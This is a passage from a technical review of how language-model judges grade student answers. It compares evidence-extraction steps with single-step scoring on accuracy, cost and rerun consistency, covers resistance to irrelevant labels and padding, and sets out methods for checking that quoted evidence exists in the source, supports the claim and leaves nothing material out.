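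They reproduced the problem with a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing. The student deserved the second-highest grade at most, but got the highest. The evaluator had put technical terms from the model answer into its instructions to the interviewer, then credited the student for knowledge those hints had elicited. A fresh reading of the whole conversation resulted in the third-highest grade, which may have been too harsh.

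It is uncertain which grades were right for the real students. The two researchers graded ten of the transcripts themselves and agreed on six. One was more lenient than both of the later AI gradings, while the other, who had written the rubric, was stricter and closer to them. The evaluator's task was also harder than the later graders' because it had to steer the conversation while assessing it. The study is therefore evidence about records built up during an exam, not records extracted from a finished answer. In both cases, a mistake in the record can carry over into the grade even when the judge can still read the original text.

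Challen and Zilles plan to use the running record only to guide the conversation. The final grade would come from a fresh reading of the transcript, and an instructor would review the attempt when the two grades differ.

### Tests with newer models

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested models without private reasoning. The ablations of Multi Trait Specialization and RULERS also mainly used such models. A model that reasons before it replies may already look for evidence, so a separate extraction step might help less. It could also help more, if the model extracts evidence more accurately.

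*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* is the closest recent test with a reasoning model. It used GPT-OSS-120B to score 1,500 stories by students in grades 6 to 8, 500 per grade. The redesigned prompts required evidence from the story, then a rationale, then a score. The researchers compared them with three kinds of ordinary prompts: instructions only, instructions with scored examples, and instructions to reason step by step.

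The redesigned prompts had higher quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) than the ordinary prompts in all nine comparisons. The gains were 0.05 to 0.09 with instructions only, 0.11 to 0.18 with examples, and 0.10 to 0.15 with step-by-step reasoning. QWK was highest for the redesigned prompts with examples, at 0.81 to 0.89, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 between human raters. It was lowest in every grade for ordinary prompts with step-by-step reasoning.

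However, the redesign changed more than the order of the reply. The new prompts defined what the score was supposed to measure and told the model not to reward anything else. They also told it to check whether copying, length or spelling could explain an impression of quality and, in borderline cases, to explain why the neighbouring score fitted less well. Each example came with an analysis of its evidence and a rationale, whereas the ordinary examples had only a score. This difference may explain why the gains were largest in that condition. The experiment is good evidence that careful prompts help, but it can't show how much the evidence step contributed.

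Singh's experiment with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to isolating the effect of asking for evidence and found it to be small, but the task was to choose between two answers rather than grade one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) includes a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and has judges list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Judging a claim is also a different task from scoring an exam answer with a rubric.

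No published experiment appears to have compared a current reasoning model's grading of student work with and without the extraction step, changing nothing else. The gains measured with GPT-4o and older models therefore aren't good evidence of how much the step would improve grading by GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### What the extra step costs

Extraction makes grading slower and more expensive. Hong and colleagues counted the average number of tokens that GPT-4o-mini read and wrote for each text.

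| Collection | Single step | AutoSCORE | RULERS | Multi Trait Specialization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 1,421 | 3,720 | 4,812 | 5,774 |
| SummHF | 1,533 | 2,155 | 3,440 | 3,843 |
| DREsS | 1,048 | 2,218 | 3,592 | 3,936 |
| WebNLG | 486 | 1,348 | 1,869 | 2,104 |

AutoSCORE used 1.4 to 2.8 times as many tokens as single-step grading, and RULERS used 2.2 to 3.8 times as many. The difference in price could be larger, because extraction requires longer replies and providers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens. RULERS also needs people to score the calibration texts, as any calibrated grader does.

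Time also matters if students are waiting for a result. AutoSCORE took longer per answer than single-step grading with all three models on the English questions. Multi Trait Specialization took about two days on one graphics card to grade the ASAP test essays with Llama2-13b-chat, or more than two minutes per essay. Newer hardware and grading several essays at once would reduce that time, but the method would still need eight replies per essay, two for each trait.

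For large models, the cost can still be low in absolute terms. The chat-based exam made a median of 20 model calls and used 80,000 tokens per attempt, which cost $0.27 at GPT-5.2's prices for both conducting and grading the exam.

A fair test would give the single-step judge the same budget. It could grade each answer several times and take the most common score, or use a better model. Frohn (2026) tested both alternatives in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, but did not compare them with extraction. The study used 900 conversations in which high school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Each call judged whether one criterion was met, and the reference was the majority verdict of three human raters.

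Repeating the call and taking a majority vote hardly helped. With GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, all at their lowest reasoning setting, voting over up to seven calls raised kappa by at most 0.016 compared with a single call. The models usually gave the same verdict each time, so a vote couldn't correct their mistakes.

Choosing another model or allowing more reasoning helped more. GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.701 without reasoning to 0.760 with a little, and further effort added almost nothing. Mini and Nano did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a kappa of 0.794 at low reasoning effort. At March 2026 prices, 1,000 of its judgments cost $3.88. A majority vote of three GPT-5.4 calls without reasoning would cost about $9.66 per 1,000 judgments and reach a kappa of only 0.714.

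The results also varied with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A single call to GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. This difference is larger than most of the gains researchers have reported from extraction. However, results for the two larger models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly changed. Hong and colleagues ran all their methods at temperature 0, so both their single-step baseline and their staged graders might have done better at another setting.

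No published study appears to have compared extraction with repeated single-step grading at equal cost. Frohn's results suggest that extra calls alone wouldn't produce gains as large as AutoSCORE's on English answers, but the tasks and models were too different to settle the question. A school or company considering extraction could run this comparison on its own human-scored answers, spending the same amount on each of three methods: extraction followed by scoring, several single-step calls, and one call to a stronger model. All three would use the same rubric and calibration.

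## How intermediate steps change consistency

An intermediate step could make a judge more consistent without making the judge more accurate. A fixed checklist or a saved set of quotations leaves the judge less freedom to weigh the same answer differently each time. But a language model also produces the extract, which can differ between runs and add variation that a single-step grader wouldn't have.

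### Three tests of consistency

Researchers test consistency by running a judge again, usually after changing something that shouldn't affect the grade. The best measure depends on what they change.

| Test | What changes | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Intraclass correlation, exact agreement, average difference in marks |
| Reworded rubric | The wording or order of the rubric | The same measures for each answer, plus the shift in the average score |
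| Irrelevant information | A label, padding or another detail that shouldn't count | The share of verdicts that change, and in which direction |

Rerunning a judge mostly reveals random variation. Rewording its rubric can also make it harsher on every answer, which a correlation between the two sets of scores would miss. Irrelevant information often pushes verdicts in a predictable direction. If adding a label such as "written by an expert" changes 10% of verdicts, nearly all in favour of the labelled answer, the label is the likely cause. Changes split equally between both directions may be noise.

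The rerun is also the baseline for the other two tests. If 10% of verdicts change when the prompt stays the same, seeing 12% change after rewording is little evidence that the wording matters.

Agreement between repeated runs depends strongly on temperature. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, summarises a test by Xue and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded each response five times. Fleiss' kappa across the runs was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies, so a single run isn't enough at that setting. *iRULER* (2026), which describes a tool for revising essays, therefore runs GPT-4.1 five times per essay at temperature 0.

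### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance from some runs giving lower scores overall than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ is the remaining variance, such as from one answer getting an unusually high score in one run. An ICC of 1 means that each answer gets the same score in every run. By a common convention, values above 0.90 are excellent and values below 0.50 are poor.

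This version, ICC(2,1), measures absolute agreement. Another version, ICC(3,1), leaves out $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$, so it doesn't fall when one run marks every student down by one point. Absolute agreement suits exams better, because students care about their mark as well as their rank.

The ICC depends on how much scores differ between answers as well as on the judge's consistency. Suppose a judge's scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.16 between runs, or a standard deviation of 0.4 marks. In a class where the variance between answers is 1.44, the ICC is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.16) = 0.90. In a class of similar students where the variance between answers is 0.16, the ICC is 0.50. The judge's scores vary by the same amount between runs in both classes, so a study should also report the typical difference in marks between runs.

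Averaging several runs reduces random variation. If one run has an ICC of $r$, the average of $k$ runs has an ICC of

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The averaged figure is higher unless the judge is already perfectly consistent. It describes the grades students receive only if the grader averages that many runs.

### What repeated-run studies found

Four recent studies had models grade the same work several times:

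- AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten computer graphics exams twice, a week apart.
- *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) split the grading of handwritten exams into yes-or-no criteria.
- Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three models rate science answers on five dimensions, such as whether an answer covers the right concepts and relates them correctly.
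- In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored GPT-5's solutions to a spaceflight problem.

The table shows the ICC for a single run. The science answers use ICC(3,1) and the others ICC(2,1).

| Graded work | Judge | Runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 handwritten exams | A model that reads images | 4 | 0.991 |
| 996 science answers | DeepSeek | 3 | 0.977 |
| 15 handwritten exams | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.96 |
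| 996 science answers | Qianwen | 3 | 0.945 |
| 996 science answers | GPT | 3 | 0.935 |
| 20 spaceflight solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0.748 |

Most of these values are high, but they don't show that detailed criteria made the judges consistent. Each set of reruns used one grading method, and Zhao and Li acknowledge that they had no comparison with a single overall score. A single-step judge might have repeated its scores just as well, as Llama-3-8B did in Tiwari's experiment.

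Individual scores can also change between runs even when the ICC is high. In Zhao and Li's study, GPT gave the same score in two runs only 36% of the time. The score was the average of five ratings from 0 to 4, so a one-point change in a single rating changed it. The average difference between runs was 0.24, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 20. That hardly matters in most cases, but it could change the result for an answer close to the pass mark.

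The most consistent model wasn't clearly the most accurate. DeepSeek repeated its scores most consistently, but its kappa with the official labels was 0.583, about the same as GPT's 0.589. Qianwen was slightly more consistent than GPT but had a kappa of only 0.494, because it rejected half of the correct answers.

Total scores can be more consistent than scores for individual questions. In AlGhamdi's study, the two totals for an exam differed by an average of 0.78 marks out of 20, and never by more than 2. But the ICC for the one drawing question was only 0.52, and Claude gave the same score both times for only 5 of 15 students. Because there were so few drawings, the 95% interval for this ICC is wide, from 0.01 to 0.80.

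The scores from Claude's two runs were also closer to each other than to the teacher's. The totals from the first run differed from the teacher's by 1.45 marks on average and were usually higher. Since both runs scored too high by the teacher's standard, averaging them wouldn't fix the overscoring.

For Gemini, averaging five runs would raise the ICC from 0.748 for a single run (95% interval 0.59 to 0.87) to 0.937. A benchmark that reports 0.937 but grades each solution only once would make its scores look much more reliable than they are.

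### How variation passes from the extract to the score

In a staged grader, both extraction and scoring can vary. If $S$ is the score and $Z$ is the extract, the variance of the score for one answer splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(S) = E[\text{Var}(S \mid Z)] + \text{Var}(E[S \mid Z])$$

The first part is the variation in scores when the scoring step runs repeatedly on the same extract, averaged over the possible extracts. The second part is the variation in the average score between extracts.

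Suppose a student's answer contains four elements worth one mark each. In 80% of runs, the extraction step finds all four and returns list A, which always scores 4. In the other 20%, it misses one and returns list B, which always scores 3. The average score is 3.8, and the variance is

$$0.8 \times (4 - 3.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (3 - 3.8)^2 = 0.16$$

All of this variance comes from extraction. If a tester saves one extracted list and reruns only the scoring step, the measured variance is zero, even though the student still has a one in five chance of losing a mark.

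Now suppose the scoring step is also inconsistent and gives list A only 3 marks in 10% of cases. The total variance rises to about 0.20, of which 0.07 comes from scoring and 0.13 from extraction. A tester who reran only the scoring step would therefore miss almost two thirds of the variance.

The tester can measure the total variation only by starting again from the student's answer in every run. Making several fresh extracts and scoring each one several times shows how much variation each step adds, and therefore which step is worth repeating. In the original example, averaging a hundred scores for list B still gives 3, but averaging the scores from five fresh extracts reduces the variance from 0.16 to 0.032.

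*Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an exam with a similar structure. One AI agent questions students about programs they have submitted, and another grades the transcript. When the system graded 50 saved transcripts five times each, the ICC was 0.978. Two separate examinations of the same student agreed far less, at about 0.32. Part of this gap probably reflects real differences in understanding, because students may understand one of their programs better than another. But Sarne and colleagues warn that the 0.978 covers only the grading of a fixed transcript. The grading agent also receives the score the questioning agent gave each answer, which probably makes its repeated grades more alike.

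The consistency of extraction can vary a lot with what the prompt asks for. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered 44 questions about the same scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between its answers was 0.664, where 1 is the closest match. It was 0.921 for factual questions, such as the paper's publication details, but only 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. The test covered just one paper, and some of the differences may be only in wording, but the results suggest that a step that copies exact words will be easier to repeat than one that explains what they show.

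Differences between extracts matter only if they change the score. In the plastics question, two valid improvements earn full credit for that part, so if a student suggests three, the extraction step can miss any one of them without affecting the mark. Under some other scoring rules, a small difference can change the result. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-6 Astra to check research papers written by AI agents, and a paper passes only if it meets every condition in the rubric. If a good paper has to meet 20 conditions and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly marked as unmet, the paper fails in 18% of runs. Under a looser rule that requires 90% of the conditions, it would fail in about 0.1% of runs. The benchmark reports results under both rules and averages four gradings.

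### Rewording the rubric

Hong and colleagues tested whether RULERS, their fixed-checklist grader, depends on how the rubric presents its criteria. They gave GPT-4o-mini three versions of each rubric. The original listed the score levels from highest to lowest, and the reversed version listed the same text from lowest to highest. The paraphrased version used different words, such as "distinct clarity and flawless reasoning" in place of "crystal clear and completely logical".

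Single-step grading and AutoSCORE agreed much less with human scores when the rubric's order was reversed, especially on the ASAP 2.0 essays. RULERS reached about the same QWK with the original and reversed rubrics on all three collections, and it outperformed the other methods with every version. The paper shows these results only in a chart. The results suggest that extraction alone doesn't make a judge robust to changes in the rubric, since AutoSCORE also extracts evidence before scoring. RULERS may do better because it turns the rubric into a checklist before grading starts.

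This test measures consistency only indirectly, though. A judge can have the same QWK with human scores under two versions of a rubric and still give many essays different marks, if it makes different mistakes with each version. A direct test would compare the two marks for each essay. Calibration may also have helped RULERS. If fitted separately for each version, it can cancel out a change that makes the judge harsher on every essay.

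A fixed checklist can also hide variation in how the model wrote it. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each rubric three times. Each conversion produced 20 items, as the prompt specified, and almost all of them had a basis in the original rubric, but the evidence they required varied. For the SummHF summaries, an average of 11.7 of the 20 items required a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2 between conversions. Once the program locks a checklist, every later run uses it, so rerunning the grader can't show whether another conversion would change the scores.

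### Labels, padding and locked evidence

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant information affects judges less when they have to record evidence first. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries at temperature 0, using three kinds of prompt:

- In direct judging, the judge chose the better summary or declared a tie, then explained its choice.
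- In criteria-based judging, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing.
- In Proof-Before-Preference, it wrote notes on the same four criteria and cited passages to support them. It then had to treat the notes as locked, score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only the notes, and add up the scores to rank the summaries.

In most tests, one model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was meant to be better. The researchers labelled one as the work of an LLM and the other as the work of an older summarising program. The judges saw the pairs without labels, with "true" labels, with the labels swapped, and with uninformative badges. In a further test, they saw swapped labels first and then the corrected ones. The table gives the range across the five judges.

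| Result | Direct | Criteria only | Locked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with swapped labels | 0% | 7–21% | 82–92% |
| Verdicts that changed after the correction | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards a padded summary, in percentage points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |

Locked evidence did best on every measure of resistance to irrelevant information. With uninformative badges, the locked judges still declared ties on 82% to 93% of pairs. Direct judges often favoured one side heavily, and Mistral chose the same side all 1,000 times.

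Judges were more susceptible to padding when they used criteria without locked evidence than when they judged directly. Their explanations also reflected the padding more often, in 48% to 70% of cases, compared with 30% to 55% for direct judging and 15% to 26% with locked evidence. One possible reason is that criteria such as completeness can seem to justify preferring a longer text. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone had a similar effect.

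Verdicts rarely changed with locked evidence partly because so many were ties. A judge that declared every pair a tie would never change its verdict, however bad it was at judging. With swapped labels and locked evidence, Llama chose a winner in only 83 of 1,000 pairs. It changed 5% of its verdicts after the correction, or about 50. If it had originally chosen a winner in all of those pairs, it changed about 60% of the 83 verdicts that weren't ties.

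Ties were usually the right verdict, because two people who checked 100 pairs declared ties on 94 and 92 of them. Without labels, the criteria-based judges also declared mostly ties, but unlike the locked judges, they changed most of those verdicts when labels were added. This is the study's best evidence that Proof-Before-Preference reduces the influence of labels rather than just producing more ties.

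It is less clear that the lock, the rule against changing the notes, is responsible. Only the Proof-Before-Preference prompt asked for scores from 0 to 5, and adding up whole-number scores for two similar summaries will often produce a tie. It was also the only prompt that required cited passages. Isolating the lock's effect would have required a version with the same notes and scores but without the rule. The judges could also have ignored the rule, since they could still read the summaries.

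The results for direct judging are harder to explain. Mistral and Zephyr chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, both with the "true" labels and with the labels swapped, so they weren't simply following the label. Yet when the researchers corrected the labels, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr 82%. They may have treated the correction as a hint that their first verdict was wrong. The paper also describes the direct judges as unable to declare a tie, although the published prompt for these judges allowed ties.

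Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 1,000 pairs per judge, chance in the choice of pairs could hardly explain a gap as large as 76% versus 22%. The study used one wording for each kind of prompt and didn't repeat its runs with different random seeds, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with another wording or seed. It also tested no large or recent models.

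Resistance to labels doesn't show that a judge is accurate, either. The judges nearly always preferred LLM summaries to those of older programs, but the paper doesn't report these results separately for each prompt, so it doesn't show whether a judge with locked evidence can still recognise a better summary or tends to call that a tie too. In Singh's experiment, a stricter lock lowered agreement with human preferences.

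## Checking that extracted evidence is true to the source

A judge can quote a student's answer and still misrepresent it. Checking an extract therefore means checking that each passage appears in the answer, that it supports what the judge says about it, and that the judge hasn't left out anything material. These checks don't assess whether the student is right, so if a student wrongly writes that plastic A stretched most, a faithful extract repeats the mistake.

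### Existence, support and omission

The student in the plastics example concluded that plastic B stretched the most and suggested a third trial and equal weights. If the judge quotes "they should repeat it in a warmer room", the extract fails the existence check because the student never suggested that.

A quotation can also be exact but misleading. Suppose a nursing student writes, "The drug is not effective in children," and the judge quotes "effective in children" as evidence that the student would give the drug to children. The quoted words appear in the answer in that order, but the student meant the opposite.

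Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the extract is wrong. Suppose the judge quotes the conclusion and the suggestion about equal weights but leaves out "They should do a third trial". Both quotations are real and relevant, but the student may lose a point because of the omission.

No single check covers all three questions.

| Check | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
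| Exact matching | Does the passage exist? | Misleading cuts |
| Approximate matching | Does a similar passage exist? | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Sentence numbers | Does the passage exist? | A real sentence that is the wrong one |
| A second model | Does the passage support the claim? | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human annotation | Did the judge leave anything out? | Passages that the annotators overlooked |

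### Looking up the exact words

Exact matching needs only a short program. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) applies it in four steps:

1. It converts curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones and reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space.
2. It looks for the quotation as one unbroken passage in the source.
3. It rejects quotations with fewer than two words or eight characters, since a word like "the" would match almost any text.
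4. It drops every quotation that fails, along with any assertion that has no valid quotation left.

The program applies these rules after the models have replied, so the models can't override them. Some systems also ignore capitalization. Deleting all punctuation would be riskier, because "2.5 mm" would then match "25 mm".

Quotations with ellipses need their own rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept one if its fragments occur in the source in the same order. They ignore fragments shorter than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. But "The drug is … effective in children" passes this test even though the ellipsis replaces "not". A grader can avoid this by forbidding ellipses and asking for two separate quotations.

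A failed match doesn't prove that the model invented the quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) looked up 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals in a database and found 90.1% of them word for word. The rate rose to 93.5% after excluding one trait whose quotations came from text that the database stored elsewhere. For the other traits with low rates, most failures also came from text stored elsewhere or from the way the database encoded quotation marks. An exam system could also fail to match real quotations if it quotes from a scan but checks against a separate transcript.

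Spelling causes failures too. If a student writes "oppurtunity" and the model corrects it while copying, the quotation fails although the evidence is real.

### Approximate matching and its threshold

Approximate matching tolerates small differences. A common measure of similarity is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching words and $T$ is the total number of words in the quotation and the source passage together. Identical passages score 1. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether research papers are new, uses this kind of comparison and accepts a quotation if its confidence score exceeds 0.6. If the system decides that an earlier paper refutes a claim of novelty but has no verified quotation to show for it, the program automatically reverses that decision.

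The measure doesn't distinguish harmless changes from serious ones. Suppose a student writes "They shoud do a thrid trial" and the model corrects both spelling mistakes. Four of the six words match, so the similarity is 2 × 4 / 12 = 0.67. If the model instead copies "The drug is not effective in children" without "not", all six words of the quotation match, and the similarity is 2 × 6 / 13 = 0.92. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the harmless correction and accept the quotation that reverses the meaning. Comparing letters instead of words would lower the score less for spelling corrections, but it would also raise the score of the quotation without "not" to 0.94.

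Researchers have to choose the threshold by testing several. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared three thresholds on the titles of 115 cited papers, which a person had also checked. At 80%, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected 1 real one. At 90%, it accepted 8 and rejected 3. At 95%, it accepted fewer invented citations but rejected about 18% of the real ones, so accuracy was no better than at 90%. The best threshold for titles may not suit quotations from student answers, which are longer and contain more mistakes.

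Sometimes the type of source matters more than the threshold. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counted 7.7% of extracted passages as invented at a threshold of 80% and 6.1% at 70%. Leaving out tables and figures reduced the rate at 80% to 1.4%. The program therefore probably failed to match many real passages because it had converted the tables and figures badly.

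A safer use of approximate matching is to find the likely passage and then check the original wording. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) used this method to find quotations in speech transcripts, where the wording often differs slightly from the official record. A program first selected likely passages, and a language model then checked only those. McCammon reports that this improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, halved the response time and cut the cost of each correct result by 87% to 96%. McCammon recommends using no language model for word-for-word quotations.

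### Sentence numbers instead of copied text

A judge can also cite evidence by number instead of copying it. The program numbers the sentences in the answer, the judge returns a number, and the program retrieves that sentence. The judge can't misspell or invent the passage, and the program only has to check that the number exists. Retrieving whole sentences also prevents a quote from dropping the "not" in "not effective in children".

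However, a wrong sentence number still retrieves a real sentence, so the mistake looks like valid evidence. The retrieved sentence can also mislead out of context, for example if the sentence before it is "Many parents believe the following." And if one sentence contains three suggestions, the number doesn't show which one the judge credited.

Hong and colleagues combine the two methods in RULERS. The judge gives a sentence number to locate the evidence and copies a short passage to narrow it down. The program then checks that the passage occurs in that sentence and flags an error if it doesn't.

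### Asking a second model about support

Code can check that "effective in children" appears in the answer, but not whether the phrase supports the judge's claim. Many systems use a second model to decide that. In the fact-checking system described above, this model, called the auditor, decides whether the quotations show that the claim is true, show that it is false, or do neither. It must also confirm that it checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. The program accepts the evidence only if the auditor confirms both and its decision matches the first model's.

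The system also limits what the auditor may infer, accepting only direct statements and numerical comparisons. To refute a claim, the auditor must copy the false part of the claim and cite the passage that contradicts it. A grader that deducts points for a factual error could follow a similar rule by quoting the error and the line of the reference answer that contradicts it.

The auditor needs the text around the quotation. If it receives only "effective in children" and the claim that the student considers the drug effective in children, it will probably find the claim well supported.

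### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

Zhang and colleagues measured existence and support separately in answers to medical questions. They had GPT-4o-mini write 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models received the relevant sections and answered in two or three sentences, with a short quotation after each claim. A program checked whether the quotations existed in the source, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether they supported the claims.

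The table's first column shows the percentage of quotations that matched the source character for character. The second shows the percentage of claims with at least one valid quotation, counting quotations with harmless formatting differences as valid. The third shows the percentage of claims whose valid quotations fully supported them.

| Model | Exact quotations | Claims with a valid quotation | Claims fully supported |
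|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.0 | 97.6 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.9 | 99.8 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5 | 96.5 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6 | 97.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 94.5 | 36.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 36.3 |
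| Kimi K3 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7 | 55.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

All but three small models copied quotations almost without error, but the quotations often did not fully support the models' claims. Claude Opus 5 copied nearly perfectly, yet its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. In two repeat runs the figure was about 43%, far below GPT-5.4's 76% to 81%.

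Most of these quotations supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy. Its quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Some models wrote longer sentences, which gave the quotation more details to support, but Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on short sentences.

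The models had mostly quoted too little evidence rather than made things up. When DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the sections they had received, it found passages that supplied the missing evidence for most partly supported claims. Counting these passages raised the share of supported claims to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4.

The original prompt was for a short passage. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 78.3% to 88.6% for GPT-5-mini. The quotations became about a quarter longer on average. The same change would be easy to make in other extraction prompts.

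The support rates depend partly on the judge. On 70 claims, DeepSeek's kappa with two of the paper's authors was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the authors' agreement with each other. But DeepSeek was stricter than the human in all 14 disagreements, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher. Grok 4.3 was stricter still, finding full support for 54% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims that had valid quotations, compared with 74% for DeepSeek.

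The judge also received only the question, the claim and the quotations, not the guideline. It couldn't tell if a model had cut "not" from the beginning of a quotation, though it could notice a missing detail, so the study doesn't show how common such misleading quotations are. The study also tested medical answers rather than grading, and it included no GPT-6 model or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Precision and recall of an extract

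To find omissions, someone has to decide what the judge should have extracted. The most direct way is for people to mark the relevant passages in a sample of answers before they see the judge's extracts. Two measures then summarise the comparison:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct passages in the extract}}{\text{all passages in the extract}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant passages that the extract includes}}{\text{all relevant passages in the answer}}$$

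Suppose another student writes, "Plastic B stretched the most. They should do a third trial, use the same weight every time and measure from the same starting length. They should also be more careful." The annotators mark four passages: the conclusion and the three specific improvements. The judge extracts "Plastic B stretched the most", "do a third trial" and "be more careful".

Two of the three extracted passages are correct, so precision is 2/3, or 0.67. The extract includes two of the four relevant passages, so recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score combines the two:

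$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.50}{0.67 + 0.50} = 0.57$$

The score can still be right. If the scoring step accepts all three passages, it finds a conclusion and two improvements and gives the answer the 3 points it deserves. But one of those points is for "be more careful", which is too vague to count, and comparing only the scores would not reveal this error.

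### What human annotators found in AutoSCORE's records

Wang and colleagues checked AutoSCORE's records against a human-annotated reference. Two trained annotators independently went through 258 science answers and 370 biology answers, about a fifth of each set, and identified the elements that the rubric requires. The researchers then resolved the annotators' disagreements to create the reference.

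The earlier accuracy figures for the science records come from this study. Agreement on whether the conclusion was valid was above chance, with a kappa of 0.79. The record gave the exact number of key elements for 85.9% of the biology answers, and its count was off by 0.16 on average.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the records are a solid basis for scoring, which is generous given the science results. More than a quarter of the records had the wrong number of improvements to the experiment's design, and even a correct count can rest on the wrong evidence, as in the example above. Wang and colleagues do not report precision and recall for individual passages, or how often the two annotators agreed before resolving their differences.

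### Human checks of evidence judgments in AuthTrace

Marking every relevant passage by hand is slow, so some researchers use a model to compare extracts with a reference. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works. Its benchmark pairs each of 2,099 questions about the writings of five Chinese authors with the passages needed to answer it. Because each author returns to the same themes, many passages seem relevant but don't support the answer. A judge grading a long essay faces a similar difficulty, since most of the essay is about the same topic.

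The main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, decided whether a system's extract covered each required passage, which gives recall, and whether each extracted passage matched a required one, which gives precision. A human annotator reviewed 1,000 decisions of each kind and agreed with 91.2% of the recall decisions and 88.4% of the precision decisions.

The precision figure is less impressive than it looks because only 2% to 20% of the passages the tested systems extracted were relevant. Most of the reviewed decisions were therefore probably rejections, and a judge that rejected everything might also have agreed with the annotator on at least 80% of the decisions. With only one annotator, we also don't know how often two people would have agreed.

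Claude Opus 4.6 selected the required passages, so the list could also contain errors. People checked 200 questions and found 97% valid. In most of the remaining cases, the passages were related to the answer but didn't fully support it. This check can detect a bad passage in the list, but it isn't designed to find a good one that Claude overlooked.

Omissions did more harm than irrelevant passages. Across systems and question types, answer correctness had a correlation of 0.96 with recall and −0.39 with precision. When Wu and colleagues increased one system's retrieved passages from 5 to 15, precision fell from 20.8% to 9.9%, but correctness rose from 54.8 to 61.4 out of 100. Irrelevant passages may do more harm in grading, where a vague suggestion can earn a student an undeserved point.

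### Different evidence for different criteria

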